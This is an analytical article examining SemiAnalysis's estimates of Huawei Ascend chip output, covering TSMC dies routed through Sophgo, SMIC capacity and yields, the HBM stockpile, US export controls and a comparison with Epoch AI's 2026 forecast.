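# SemiAnalysis's estimates of Huawei Ascend production: dies, memory and finished chips

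## What SemiAnalysis counted, and what it found

Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, designs the Ascend family of data-centre chips for training and running large AI models. Ascends are the leading Chinese-designed chips of this kind, which are known as accelerators. US export rules have barred foreign factories from making Huawei's chips since 2020, and have also restricted the specialised memory that AI chips need since December 2024. The number of Ascends Huawei can still produce is therefore one test of whether the rules work.

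In April and September 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 units. That is about four times the ceiling of 200,000 reported in Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*, which covers congressional testimony by a US Commerce Department official. SemiAnalysis also forecast that output would fall steeply in 2026.

### Why outsiders have to estimate

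Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend chips it makes, and it has a motive for secrecy because some of its parts reached it in breach of US export controls. Most AI chip companies don't publish such counts either, according to the methodology for the research group Epoch AI's dataset of AI chip sales, but some release figures that analysts can use. Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter, which an analyst can divide by an estimated price per chip. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, lists units made and sold in its annual report. For Huawei, Epoch combines the estimates of other analysts, including SemiAnalysis.

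SemiAnalysis starts from the parts. These are easier to trace than a finished Ascend chip going from Huawei to a Chinese data centre, because they pass through foreign suppliers and distributors, some of which publish their revenue.

SemiAnalysis describes itself as an independent research firm covering the whole chip and AI supply chain, with a newsletter that has more than 318,000 subscribers, data models for institutions, and a consulting arm. Its "Accelerator & HBM Model" estimates chip shipments from equipment requirements, wafer starts and packaging orders, and the Huawei figures presumably draw on it. The model is sold separately from the newsletter, which SemiAnalysis calls "the public layer" on its page for *Core Research*, a subscription service for investors. Both Huawei reports are newsletter posts with a free opening and a paid remainder. Newsletter readers can check whether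 the published figures fit together, but they have to take most of the inputs on trust.

### From wafer to finished chip

"Chip" can mean a single piece of silicon or the complete packaged device, as Epoch AI points out in its September 2026 report on Huawei's chip roadmap. The 805,000 units are packaged devices. Making one takes three kinds of work, often in different companies' factories.

The first is the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. A foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) prints many copies of the circuit onto a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across, and then cuts it up. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, calculates that a wafer fits 120 of the 456 mm² computing dies used in the original Ascend 910, from 2019. The dies in Huawei's best chip of 2025 are larger, about 665 mm² according to Epoch, so fewer fit. Some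 dies on every wafer have defects, and larger dies are more likely to have them. The share of dies that work is called the yield.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from other factories. A memory maker produces dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and stacks them. The stack holds a lot of data in a small area and can move it very quickly, provided it sits right beside the logic die.

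The last step is packaging, in which an assembler mounts the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer. The interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon dense with copper wiring, carries data between them. Packaging has its own yield, and a failed package is expensive because it may waste good logic dies and memory.

SemiAnalysis's estimate concerns two Ascend models, and everything that follows depends on what goes into each:

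- **Ascend 910B:** one logic die and four 16 GB stacks, for 64 GB of memory. CSET worked out the memory layout from technical documents for the chips and for servers containing them. One variant, the 910B4, appears to have only two stacks.
- **Ascend 910C:** two logic dies and eight 16 GB stacks, for 128 GB. The two identical dies and eight stacks appear in Huawei's own description of the chip, in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Confusingly, Huawei there calls it just "Ascend 910", which is also the name of the 2019 chip.

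### The scarcest part sets the output

A logic die without memory is no use as an AI chip, and neither is memory without a logic die. So whichever part runs out first sets the number of finished chips:

finished chips = min(good logic dies ÷ dies per chip, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip) × packaging yield

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers in brackets, and "good" dies are those left after the foundry discards the defective ones.

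Suppose a manufacturer that makes only 910Cs has 100 good dies and 320 memory stacks. The dies are enough for 50 chips and the stacks for 40, so it assembles 40 packages and has 20 dies left over. If nine in ten packages work, it ends up with 36 chips. More dies wouldn't increase output, but another 80 stacks would let it use the leftover dies and raise output to 45 chips.

Suppose the same manufacturer makes 910Bs instead. Its 320 stacks now go into 80 packages, of which 72 work, so it gets twice as many units from the same silicon and memory. Both models need four stacks per die (except the 910B4), so the choice between them doesn't affect which part runs out first. But because it changes the unit count so much, comparing Ascend "units" between years or between analysts can mislead.

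The formula assumes that interposers and packaging lines are plentiful. It also does not account for parts carried over from one year to the next or for production time. Manufacturers keep unused parts for later years, and Huawei entered 2025 with large stockpiles. Epoch's model of chips with Chinese-made memory allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to the finished chip, so a wafer begun in October counts towards the next year's output.

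### The two reports and their figures

SemiAnalysis published its first estimate on 16 April 2025 in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball, Xie and five co-authors, 2025). The article describes a system that links 384 of Huawei's 910C chips across 16 racks and competes with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. It also estimates how many 910Cs China could make, based on two stocks of parts. Huawei had obtained 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, by ordering through another company. It had also stockpiled 13 million HBM stacks, with Samsung as the main supplier, before US controls on memory took effect.

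On 8 September, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) turned to production in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. They kept both stock figures, added yearly unit counts, and forecast the supply of Chinese-made logic dies from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and memory from CXMT, the country's main DRAM maker. They concluded that HBM had replaced logic dies as the scarce part. SemiAnalysis still recommended both reports in a later article on CXMT.

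| Quantity | SemiAnalysis's figure | Report | Status in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies Huawei received from TSMC | 2.9 million ("more than" in September) | April and September | Past |
| Foreign HBM stacks stockpiled | 13 million | April and September | Past |
| Ascend units, 2024 | 507,000, most of them 910Bs | September | Past |
| Ascend units, 2025 | 805,000, of which 653,000 are 910Cs | September | Part past, part forecast |
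| Ascend 910C units, 2026, without new foreign HBM | 250,000–300,000 | September | Forecast |

"Past" in the last column means that the event had already happened, but those numbers are also SemiAnalysis estimates. The 2025 figure is partly a forecast, because almost four months of the year remained when it was published, and the 2026 figure assumes no smuggled memory. In the second row, SemiAnalysis attributed the 13 million stacks to Huawei in April, but in September it described them as procured by "China", which could include stacks that went to other chip designers.

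The April figures agree with the number of dies and memory stacks each chip needs. Patel and colleagues wrote then that the TSMC dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. At one die per 910B and two per 910C, that comes to exactly 2.9 million dies. Their 13 million memory stacks, at eight per chip, are enough for 1.625 million 910Cs, which they gave as 1.6 million. Neither calculation allows for packages that fail, so the chip figures are best read as upper limits, and real output would be lower.

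Unit counts understate how much Huawei's production grew, because a 910C contains two logic dies and a 910B contains one. Units rose 59 percent from 2024 to 2025, from 507,000 to 805,000. If 653,000 of the 2025 units are 910Cs and the other 152,000 are 910Bs, together they contain about 1.46 million logic dies. For 2024, Epoch AI attributes to SemiAnalysis a split of 450,000 910Bs and around 50,000 910Cs, which together contain about 550,000 dies. On these figures, the number of logic dies in Huawei's finished chips rose to more than two and a half times its 2024 level. The decline forecast for 2026 is similar by either measure, at 63 to 69 percent in units and 59 to 66 percent in dies, because 910Cs already contained nine-tenths of the 2025 dies.

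### Capacity, dies, finished chips and shipments

A good deal of the argument over Huawei's output comes from people using "production" for four different quantities.

*Capacity* is what a factory could make if it ran full, usually measured in wafers per month. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for its most advanced chips at 45,000 wafers per month by the end of 2025, and called that estimate conservative. Ascend dies take up a fairly small share of this capacity. SMIC also makes Huawei's phone processors, which are much smaller and so give more working dies per wafer.

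*Dies made* counts the working dies from those wafers. SemiAnalysis forecast in September that SMIC would produce enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. At two dies per 910C and one per 910B, that is nearly 2.5 million dies.

*Finished chips* are the packages that hold both logic and memory and pass their tests. The 805,000 figure counts these. Patel and colleagues state that TSMC's and SMIC's dies would have allowed more, but that Huawei would not exceed this figure because it lacked the HBM.

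*Shipments* are finished chips that have left for a customer. They differ from output by the change in inventory. In 2025, for example, Cambricon made 127,673 units of all kinds and sold 117,436, a gap of 8 percent. Nobody outside Huawei can separate its shipments from its output, and SemiAnalysis does not try to. Its September report treats the two as one number in the phrase "production is 507k Ascend units shipped in 2024". An 8 percent error would not change the broad picture, but it would make the last digits of 507,000 and 805,000 meaningless.

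Patel and colleagues are not always careful about the other boundaries either. Near the start of the September report, they expect Huawei "to be able to make millions of chips this year". Later they give a figure of 1.5 million chips' worth of SMIC dies, and then one of 1,175,000 units for 2025 if every logic die could have had memory. These are all estimates of what Huawei could have made with enough HBM, and their only estimate of what it would make is 805,000. Packaging losses and the months between die and chip may explain why 1,175,000 is lower than 1.5 million, even though Huawei also had TSMC dies.

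At least one trade publication has got this wrong. Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* gives 805,000 as the number of 910Cs that Huawei had the foundry capacity to make each year, and says the memory shortage kept it from making that many. This is wrong because SemiAnalysis's 805,000 includes 152,000 910Bs and already accounts for the memory shortage. Anyone relying on the article would conclude that SemiAnalysis put Huawei's real output at some unstated number below 805,000, and would see less of a conflict with the Commerce Department than there is.

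## Logic dies from TSMC and SMIC

TSMC made a large stock of Ascend logic dies in 2023 and 2024 for a customer that passed them on to Huawei, and SMIC makes them in Shanghai. If SemiAnalysis's count of 2.9 million TSMC dies is roughly right, they were enough for every Ascend it counts in 2024 and 2025, so the 805,000 figure hardly depends on SMIC's production, though forecasts for later years do.

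### The Sophgo orders

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC die inside an Ascend 910B. Heise's *Surprise* describes how the firm bought a Huawei accelerator card, the Atlas 300T A2, and sanded down its processor. Earlier reports had named SMIC as the manufacturer.

The die matched one that TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer allied with the cryptocurrency-hardware company Bitmain. Sophgo had ordered the die as if it were its own product. Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* reports that TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and informed the US and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied any link to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*.

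US export rules reach TSMC's factories in Taiwan because their equipment contains US technology. The Commerce Department opened an investigation, and on 8 April 2025 two unnamed people told Reuters that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more. Reuters' *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine* says the rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. Eight days later, Patel and colleagues wrote prematurely that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion". The department normally begins with a proposed charging letter, which gives the company 30 days to respond. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* found no official action at that point. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China (2026), still described the penalty as "potential" in a letter to the department.

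Under the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, the government has also required foundries since January 2025 to presume that any chip made on a 16 nm process or better is a restricted AI chip, and to get a licence unless an exception applies. The rule's legal force is uncertain because the licence requirement first appeared in a different regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would not enforce. Moolenaar asked the department in his letter to confirm that the foundry rule still applies, though he believed that TSMC was complying. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), wrote in July 2026 that the loophole "remains open today".

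Whether Huawei still gets TSMC wafers matters for the die count because SemiAnalysis treats TSMC's dies as a fixed stock that Huawei is using up. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues mentioned a rumour that Huawei was still getting the wafers through another company, but said they could not verify it. TSMC rejected the claim in a statement to Zuhair, reported in *Huawei Is Still Reportedly Sourcing Chips From TSMC*.

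### Two million dies or three

There are three published counts of the dies Huawei received, all from early 2025. The lowest is in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. In April Lennart Heim, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, told Reuters that nearly 3 million chips matching Sophgo's design had "likely ended up with Huawei". SemiAnalysis published its estimate of 2.9 million the following week.

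These figures are compatible, since "more than 2 million" is a lower limit, but it is unclear how many of them are independent. CSIS attributes its figure to government officials, though Heim commented on a draft of its report. Reuters did not report how Heim reached his number, and SemiAnalysis did not explain its own when publishing it, so those two estimates could come from the same people or documents.

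Later official documents add no independent evidence. Moolenaar's House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote of "nearly three million chips" in a December 2025 letter, but it took that figure from the Reuters article, which got it from Heim. The committee's August 2026 letter cites SemiAnalysis.

The value of the orders is no more certain. Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo. They may have got that figure by halving the $1 billion fine reported in the press, on the basis that the fine was twice the value of the transactions.

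Still, it allows a rough check. CSIS estimates that a wafer has room for about 80 Ascend dies, so 2.9 million dies take at least 36,000 wafers. If TSMC charged $10,000 per wafer (a reasonable assumption for its 7 nm process), $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers with room for 4 million dies, and 73 percent would have to work to reach 2.9 million. That is a high yield for such a large die. CSIS puts the yield of defect-free Nvidia processors at about 41.5 percent when they moved to the same TSMC process in 2020. TSMC had several more years to improve before the Sophgo orders, and Huawei may have been able to use dies with minor faults. Otherwise, the orders were worth more than $500 million, or the 2.9 million includes dies that don't work.

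SemiAnalysis had earlier thought the TSMC supply was much smaller. In autumn 2024, its *Fab Whack-A-Mole* put the supply at "thousands" of wafers from Sophgo and other design firms, and called this low compared with SMIC's output. Six months later, SemiAnalysis said TSMC had made the "vast majority" of 910Bs and 910Cs. New evidence may well have justified changing the estimate, but the change shows how little outsiders knew about where Huawei's dies came from.

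### What the teardowns can show

Foundries leave recognisable structures in the silicon, so a laboratory can tell who made a die. Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910Bs and 910Cs, and that every one contained TSMC dies. TechInsights's evidence probably came from the 910B, because the firm did not announce its first analyses of a 910C until August (TechInsights, 2025).

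The 910C results became public that autumn. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had examined multiple samples and concluded that TSMC made the logic dies. The memory was also foreign. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the logic die was the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a newer one, and that the company had since stopped making it.

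So Huawei was definitely putting TSMC dies into its best chip, but Bloomberg says only that "at least some" of the chips had them. If half of all 910Cs contained SMIC dies, three chips picked at random would still all have TSMC dies one time in eight. Laboratories also don't pick at random. They take the chips they can get, which may be from the earliest batches, when SMIC's contribution would have been smallest. A teardown also can't show how many dies are still in storage. The results fit SemiAnalysis's view that TSMC made most of the dies, but they would also fit a stockpile of 2 million dies.

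### Enough for two years of chips

SemiAnalysis's April figures of 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs don't account for chips that fail in packaging. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging. If the same was true of 910Bs, the stockpile would be enough for about 600,000 910Bs and 790,000 910Cs.

The September report counts finished chips, so here the calculation runs the other way. The chips for 2024 contain about 550,000 dies and those for 2025 about 1.46 million, or 2.0 million in all. Huawei must have used more than that, because dies in failed packages are lost:

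- If every package worked, it used 2.0 million dies.
- If 80 percent worked, it used 2.5 million.
- If 75 percent worked, it used 2.7 million.

All of these are below 2.9 million. Huawei would have needed SMIC's dies only if fewer than 69 percent of packages worked. SemiAnalysis says its totals include dies from both foundries, and SMIC surely contributed some. But distrusting SemiAnalysis's view of SMIC is not in itself a reason to reject the 805,000 figure.

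If Huawei received a stockpile of only 2 million dies, SMIC had to supply about 500,000 over the two years, assuming an 80 percent packaging yield.

### SMIC's capacity and yield

To forecast SMIC's output, SemiAnalysis needs four numbers:

working dies per month = wafers per month × share given to Ascend × dies per wafer × yield

Patel and colleagues expect SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below to grow from 45,000 wafers per month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. CSIS's sources gave similar figures for 7 nm alone: 20,000 wafers per month at the start of 2025 and a target of 50,000 by the end of that year. SMIC had plenty of lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers, but was short of US tools for etching, deposition and inspection. According to CSIS's sources, SMIC got these tools from three Chinese factories that had been able to buy them legally. Two of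 them, SiEn and Pensun, had told their US suppliers that they would make only older types of chip.

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for 106 Ascend dies of 665 mm² if no space were wasted. CSIS estimates about 80 per wafer because rectangular dies don't fit neatly into a circle.

Yield is the least certain of the four. Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) cites a November 2024 Reuters report of about 20 percent for the 910C and also gives a reported 50 percent for the 910B. The two chips use the same die, so these numbers probably measure different things, perhaps whole packages in one case and single dies in the other. Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that the 910C's yield had risen to nearly 40 percent. CSIS's sources said this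 was wrong and the yield was still 20 percent. CSIS suggests that the higher number may include dies that work but fall short of full performance. SemiAnalysis describes its own yield assumptions as conservative.

The table shows what these figures imply if all the wafers in each row go to Ascend dies.

| Wafers per month | Dies per year before yield | Working dies at 20% yield | Working dies at 40% yield |
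|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 19.2 million | 3.8 million | 7.7 million |
| 45,000 (all capacity, end of 2025) | 43.2 million | 8.6 million | 17.3 million |
| 60,000 (all capacity, 2026) | 57.6 million | 11.5 million | 23.0 million |
| 80,000 (all capacity, 2027) | 76.8 million | 15.4 million | 30.7 million |

Patel and colleagues can't be right when they write in the September report that at most 20,000 wafers per month are needed "to produce millions of Ascend die per month". That many wafers hold only 1.6 million dies, of which 320,000 to 640,000 work at yields of 20 to 40 percent. If the quoted "per month" is a slip for "per year", the claim is reasonable and would agree with their statement that SMIC's full capacity could produce "tens of millions per year", which the table supports for 2026 at either yield.

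### How many Ascend dies SMIC made

Huawei, SMIC's most important customer, partly decides what share of wafers goes to Ascend rather than to its phone processors, which are made on the same production line. The Kirin 9000S phone processor measures about 107 mm², according to 3DTested, less than a sixth of the Ascend die, and CSIS puts SMIC's yield on such chips at 50 to 70 percent. Patel and colleagues argue that Huawei could switch wafers to AI chips with little harm to China, because TSMC can still make phone chips for Oppo and Xiaomi. CSIS expects less of a shift, since Huawei also needs 7 nm chips for laptops and telecoms equipment.

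SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would produce nearly 2.5 million Ascend dies in 2025. At 20 percent yield, that would take 13,000 wafers a month throughout the year, about two-thirds of the capacity CSIS reports for the start of 2025. At 40 percent yield, it would take 6,500 a month, or a third of that capacity. Neither share is easy to reconcile with the September report's own remark that Ascend gets "a relatively low percentage" of SMIC's capacity, unless most of the production came late in the year.

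The forecast is also hard to reconcile with Patel and colleagues' claim that without the TSMC stockpile Huawei's production "would be much lower". At 80 percent packaging yield, the 805,000 chips of 2025 needed only about 1.8 million dies, so 2.5 million from SMIC would have been more than enough for that year. Many of SMIC's dies may have come too late to use in 2025, or the figure may include TSMC's dies, although the report attributes all 2.5 million to SMIC.

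The second reading would also help explain the report's figure of 1,175,000 chips for 2025 if memory were unlimited. The forecast dies are enough for just under 1.5 million chips, and if 80 percent of packages work, that leaves about 1,175,000. But if all those dies are SMIC's, this calculation omits whatever remained of the TSMC stockpile. Patel and colleagues give both figures without reconciling them.

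In its December 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on China wrote that it was "far from clear" that China could produce the 910C at scale, "or even at all", citing the teardown and a report that Huawei's next design would be less capable. If the committee is right about SMIC, the 2025 total could still be correct, because TSMC's dies could cover it. But it would be harder to defend the claims that SMIC is "no longer the bottleneck" and that memory alone limits production once the stockpile is gone.

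Huawei's newer Ascend 950 has two logic dies of about 400 mm² each, while the 910C has two of about 665 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve yield, since the 950 relies much more on SMIC. Defects are spread roughly evenly across a wafer, so the chance that a die has none falls exponentially with its area. In the simplest model, yield = e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per unit area and A is the die's area. A process that produces working dies 20 percent of the time at 665 mm² would do so about 38 percent of the time at 400 mm². A wafer also fits about 140 of the smaller dies instead of 80 of the larger ones, so it would yield more than 50 working dies instead of 16.

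At two dies per chip, that is roughly 27 chips per wafer instead of 8, before packaging losses. A company with good yields on large dies would have gained much less from the redesign. This suggests that SMIC still had poor yields on dies as large as the 910C's when Huawei settled on the 950, though SMIC could have been making them in large numbers and discarding most of them.

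## Memory, and the forecast for 2026

SemiAnalysis says a memory shortage limited Huawei to 805,000 units in 2025. Chinese factories had shipped very little HBM when the September report came out, so Huawei depended on foreign stacks, most of them bought before US controls took hold. If Huawei had more of these stacks than SemiAnalysis thinks, its output did not have to fall as far in 2026 as SemiAnalysis forecast.

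### Thirteen million stacks

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that Samsung had directly supplied China with 11.4 million HBM stacks. By their count, Samsung shipped 7 million of these between 2 December 2024, when the US announced its controls, and 31 December, when exporters had to start complying. They put the total at 13 million after including other suppliers and other "methods of shipment". The other suppliers probably include SK Hynix, Samsung's Korean rival, because the 910C teardown found HBM from both companies.

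Patel and colleagues say the rush happened because Samsung had HBM to sell, having failed to win a place in the supply chain for Western AI chips, and because the US government and the press had signalled the controls for months. Chinese customers bought the stacks and passed them on to Huawei.

Samsung could have supplied seven million HBM stacks in 29 days only if it had most of them ready. HBM takes months to make, so Samsung can't have started them after the announcement.

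The dates are correct, but Patel and colleagues wrongly describe the controls as covering "anything more advanced than HBM2E". HBM comes in generations (HBM2, HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4), and the controls also covered HBM2E itself. Most of the stockpile was HBM2E, according to Epoch AI, and Samsung could have kept selling it legally if SemiAnalysis's description were right.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls, set out the rule in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule restricts any stack whose "memory bandwidth density", its bandwidth divided by its area, is above 2 GB per second per square millimetre. The bureau states that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this threshold. *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced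 Computing* (2024), a summary by the law firm Covington, describes the threshold as "HBM2".

The HBM2E in the 910C is well above the rule's limit on bandwidth per unit area. The chip's eight stacks provide 3.2 TB/s of bandwidth, or 400 GB/s each. A stack that fast would have to cover at least 200 mm² to fall outside the rule, but HBM2E stacks cover only about 110 mm². The rule has a licence exception for stacks below 3.3 GB/s per mm², but it is for US and allied companies that send memory to packaging plants and track what comes back, so it would not allow a sale to Huawei.

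SemiAnalysis's mistake doesn't affect its count, and the correct reading of the rule supports its argument. The rule covers HBM2E, so legal supply to Huawei stopped at the end of 2024, leaving only a finite stock and whatever buyers could smuggle.

### Outside evidence on the Samsung figure

Nobody else has published a count of the stacks, but several reports say Chinese firms bought heavily. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024) cites three sources who said in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others had been stockpiling Samsung HBM since early that year. One source said China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. Most of the buyers wanted HBM2E, according to Asia Times.

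The timing also has some support. I-Connect007's *Server DRAM and HBM Continue to Drive Growth* reports that Samsung began concentrated HBM shipments only towards the end of 2024, but doesn't name the customers. The Korea Times (2025) reported that Samsung expected weak HBM sales in the first quarter of 2025, partly because of the export controls and partly because big customers were switching to newer HBM. Early buying by Chinese customers would help explain the weak sales, though losing those customers would have reduced Samsung's sales anyway.

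Samsung's revenue allows a rough check on the figure of 7 million stacks. At 16 GB each, they hold 112 million GB. At the $15 per GB that Epoch AI assumes for smuggled HBM, they would have cost $1.7 billion, or 15 percent of the $11.25 billion that I-Connect007 gives for Samsung's DRAM revenue in the quarter. Legal HBM2E was probably cheaper. The sale would fit within that revenue, but Samsung's DRAM revenue rose by only about $550 million from the previous quarter, so most of the $1.7 billion would have had to replace other sales. That could have happened, since I-Connect007 reports falling demand for older PC and phone memory. Still, 3 million stacks would fit the revenue at least as well as 7 million.

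Some HBM allegedly kept arriving after the deadline. In April 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that CoAsia Electronics, the sole distributor of Samsung's HBM in Greater China, was supplying HBM2E to Faraday, a chip-design service company, and that the memory was ending up with Chinese companies. Their published evidence was CoAsia's revenue, which rose sharply in 2025 just after the controls took effect. They called the trade "technically allowed" in April and smuggling in September. By September they believed it had stopped, because CoAsia's revenue had returned to normal. Revenue filings can't establish how much of the money came from HBM or where the memory went.

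### What was left at the end of 2025

Thirteen million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, about twice the 805,000 chips Huawei made in 2025. But the stacks also had to cover Huawei's 2024 production, packages that failed, and the needs of other Chinese designers.

The chips that SemiAnalysis counts for 2024 and 2025 contain about 2.0 million logic dies and, at four memory stacks per die, about 8 million stacks. If 80 percent of packages worked, Huawei used 10 million stacks to make them. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. On those numbers, Huawei had only about 0.4 million stacks left.

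Yet Epoch AI finds enough memory in the stockpile for another 280,000 910Cs. Its result differs because it subtracts only the memory used for chips made in late 2024 and 2025. It estimates that production at 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks, and making them used up 7.6 million at the same packaging yield. The table shows both calculations and a third that assumes Huawei got every stack.

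| Assumption | Stacks Huawei received | Stacks used | Stacks left | 910Cs they could still make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei got 80%; all 2024 and 2025 chips count | 10.4 million | 10.0 million | 0.4 million | under 40,000 |
| Huawei got 80%; only late-2024 and 2025 chips count (Epoch AI) | 10.4 million | 7.6 million | 2.8 million | 280,000 |
| Huawei got 100%; all 2024 and 2025 chips count | 13.0 million | 10.0 million | 3.0 million | about 300,000 |

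Whether to subtract the stacks used in the earlier 2024 chips depends on what the 13 million figure covers. If it covers every stack China had bought, they should be subtracted, and the first row is right. If it covers only the stacks in warehouses when the controls arrived, it already excludes those used in the earlier chips, and Epoch AI is right not to subtract them.

SemiAnalysis's wording supports both readings, since Patel and colleagues described the stacks as a stockpile in April and as "procured" in September. The Samsung figures suggest that the 13 million is everything China had bought, because 4.4 million of the 11.4 million stacks arrived outside the December rush and Chinese firms had been buying since the start of 2024. Some of that early memory surely went into the 910Bs made in 2024.

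SemiAnalysis's other claims also fit the first row best. After making its 2024 chips, Huawei would have had about 7.6 million stacks for 2025, and 805,000 chips needed 7.3 million. So it would have run out around the end of the year, as Patel and colleagues predicted. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei finished 2025 with 2.8 million unused stacks. In that case, something other than memory must have limited that year's output, unless Huawei was saving stacks.

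The margin in the first row is small, though. At CSIS's packaging yield of 75 percent, Huawei would have needed 10.7 million stacks, slightly more than it had. The September total may include memory that arrived after the ban, since it covers other methods of shipment. In that case, Epoch AI has counted some stacks twice, because it adds smuggled memory to the 13 million.

### The forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 chips

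For 2026, Patel and colleagues assume that Huawei has used up its foreign HBM and gets no more, which leaves CXMT as its only supplier. They expect CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

At eight stacks per chip, 2 million HBM stacks are enough for 250,000 chips, and 300,000 chips would need 2.4 million stacks. Both chip totals assume that every package works and that Huawei gets all of CXMT's HBM. With an 80 percent packaging yield, the range falls to 200,000–240,000 chips.

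CXMT has plenty of DRAM capacity. Patel and colleagues put it at just over 250,000 wafers per month and think less than half of that would be enough for tens of millions of HBM stacks. In September 2025, CXMT lacked the equipment to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, which needs vertical connections through each die and a way to stack the dies. Patel and colleagues consider the conversion inevitable, so their forecast is a guess about how quickly CXMT can install the machines and raise its yields. They call the forecast "somewhat conservative".

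SemiAnalysis says Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were not a limit. That would take more than 10 million logic dies, which is nearly everything SMIC's advanced lines could make in a year at a 20 percent yield if they made no phone processors. Huawei would never have given up phone processors, so the gap between 5 million and 300,000 overstates how much the memory controls reduce its output.

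As further evidence that memory was the constraint, Patel and colleagues point out that Beijing asked Washington in trade talks to relax controls on HBM, but didn't ask for more access to TSMC or lithography machines. This is suggestive, though Chinese negotiators may have asked only for what they thought they could get.

### Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million

A year later, Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 was 1.5 million Ascends, five to six times SemiAnalysis's figure. It has four parts:

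| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM left from the stockpile, including stacks that smuggling in 2025 had saved | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are the part of Epoch AI's estimate that corresponds to SemiAnalysis's forecast, and the two figures nearly agree. This is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for the number of wafers CXMT devotes to HBM, which are 5,000 per month at the end of 2025 and 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI treats these as year-end rates and assumes a five-month production lag, which together cut its 2026 figure to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

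The two forecasts also count different chips. Epoch AI counts 950DTs and assumes that those made in 2026 have 96 GB of memory each, while SemiAnalysis counts 910Cs, which have 128 GB. So Epoch AI's 240,000 chips contain 23 million GB of Chinese HBM, and SemiAnalysis's 250,000 to 300,000 contain 32 to 38 million GB. Much of this difference comes from Epoch AI's assumption that Huawei gets only 75 percent of CXMT's HBM and the rest goes to designers such as Cambricon.

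The totals are so far apart because of the other 1.26 million chips. About 280,000 of them use what Epoch AI believes was left of the stockpile. If Epoch AI is wrong and Huawei had used nearly all of it by the end of 2025, most of those 280,000 chips should be removed from the estimate.

Another 230,000 chips depend on smuggling. These include 150,000 910Cs that would use stockpiled HBM, because Epoch AI thinks HBM smuggled in 2025 went into that year's chips and left more of the stockpile for 2026. It estimates smuggling by treating CoAsia's and Faraday's unusually high revenue as sales of HBM at $15 per GB, and calls the result "highly speculative". If the two companies charged twice as much, the same revenue would mean half as many chips. SemiAnalysis can't be faulted for leaving out smuggled memory, since its forecast explicitly assumed there would be none.

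That leaves the 750,000 950PRs, which SemiAnalysis did not foresee.

### A chip built around other memory

Patel and colleagues had considered whether Huawei could avoid HBM by using slower types of memory, including LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones. They dismissed the idea, calling such memory "not suitable" for leading language models or for running models on a large scale. Huawei presented the Ascend 950 later that month.

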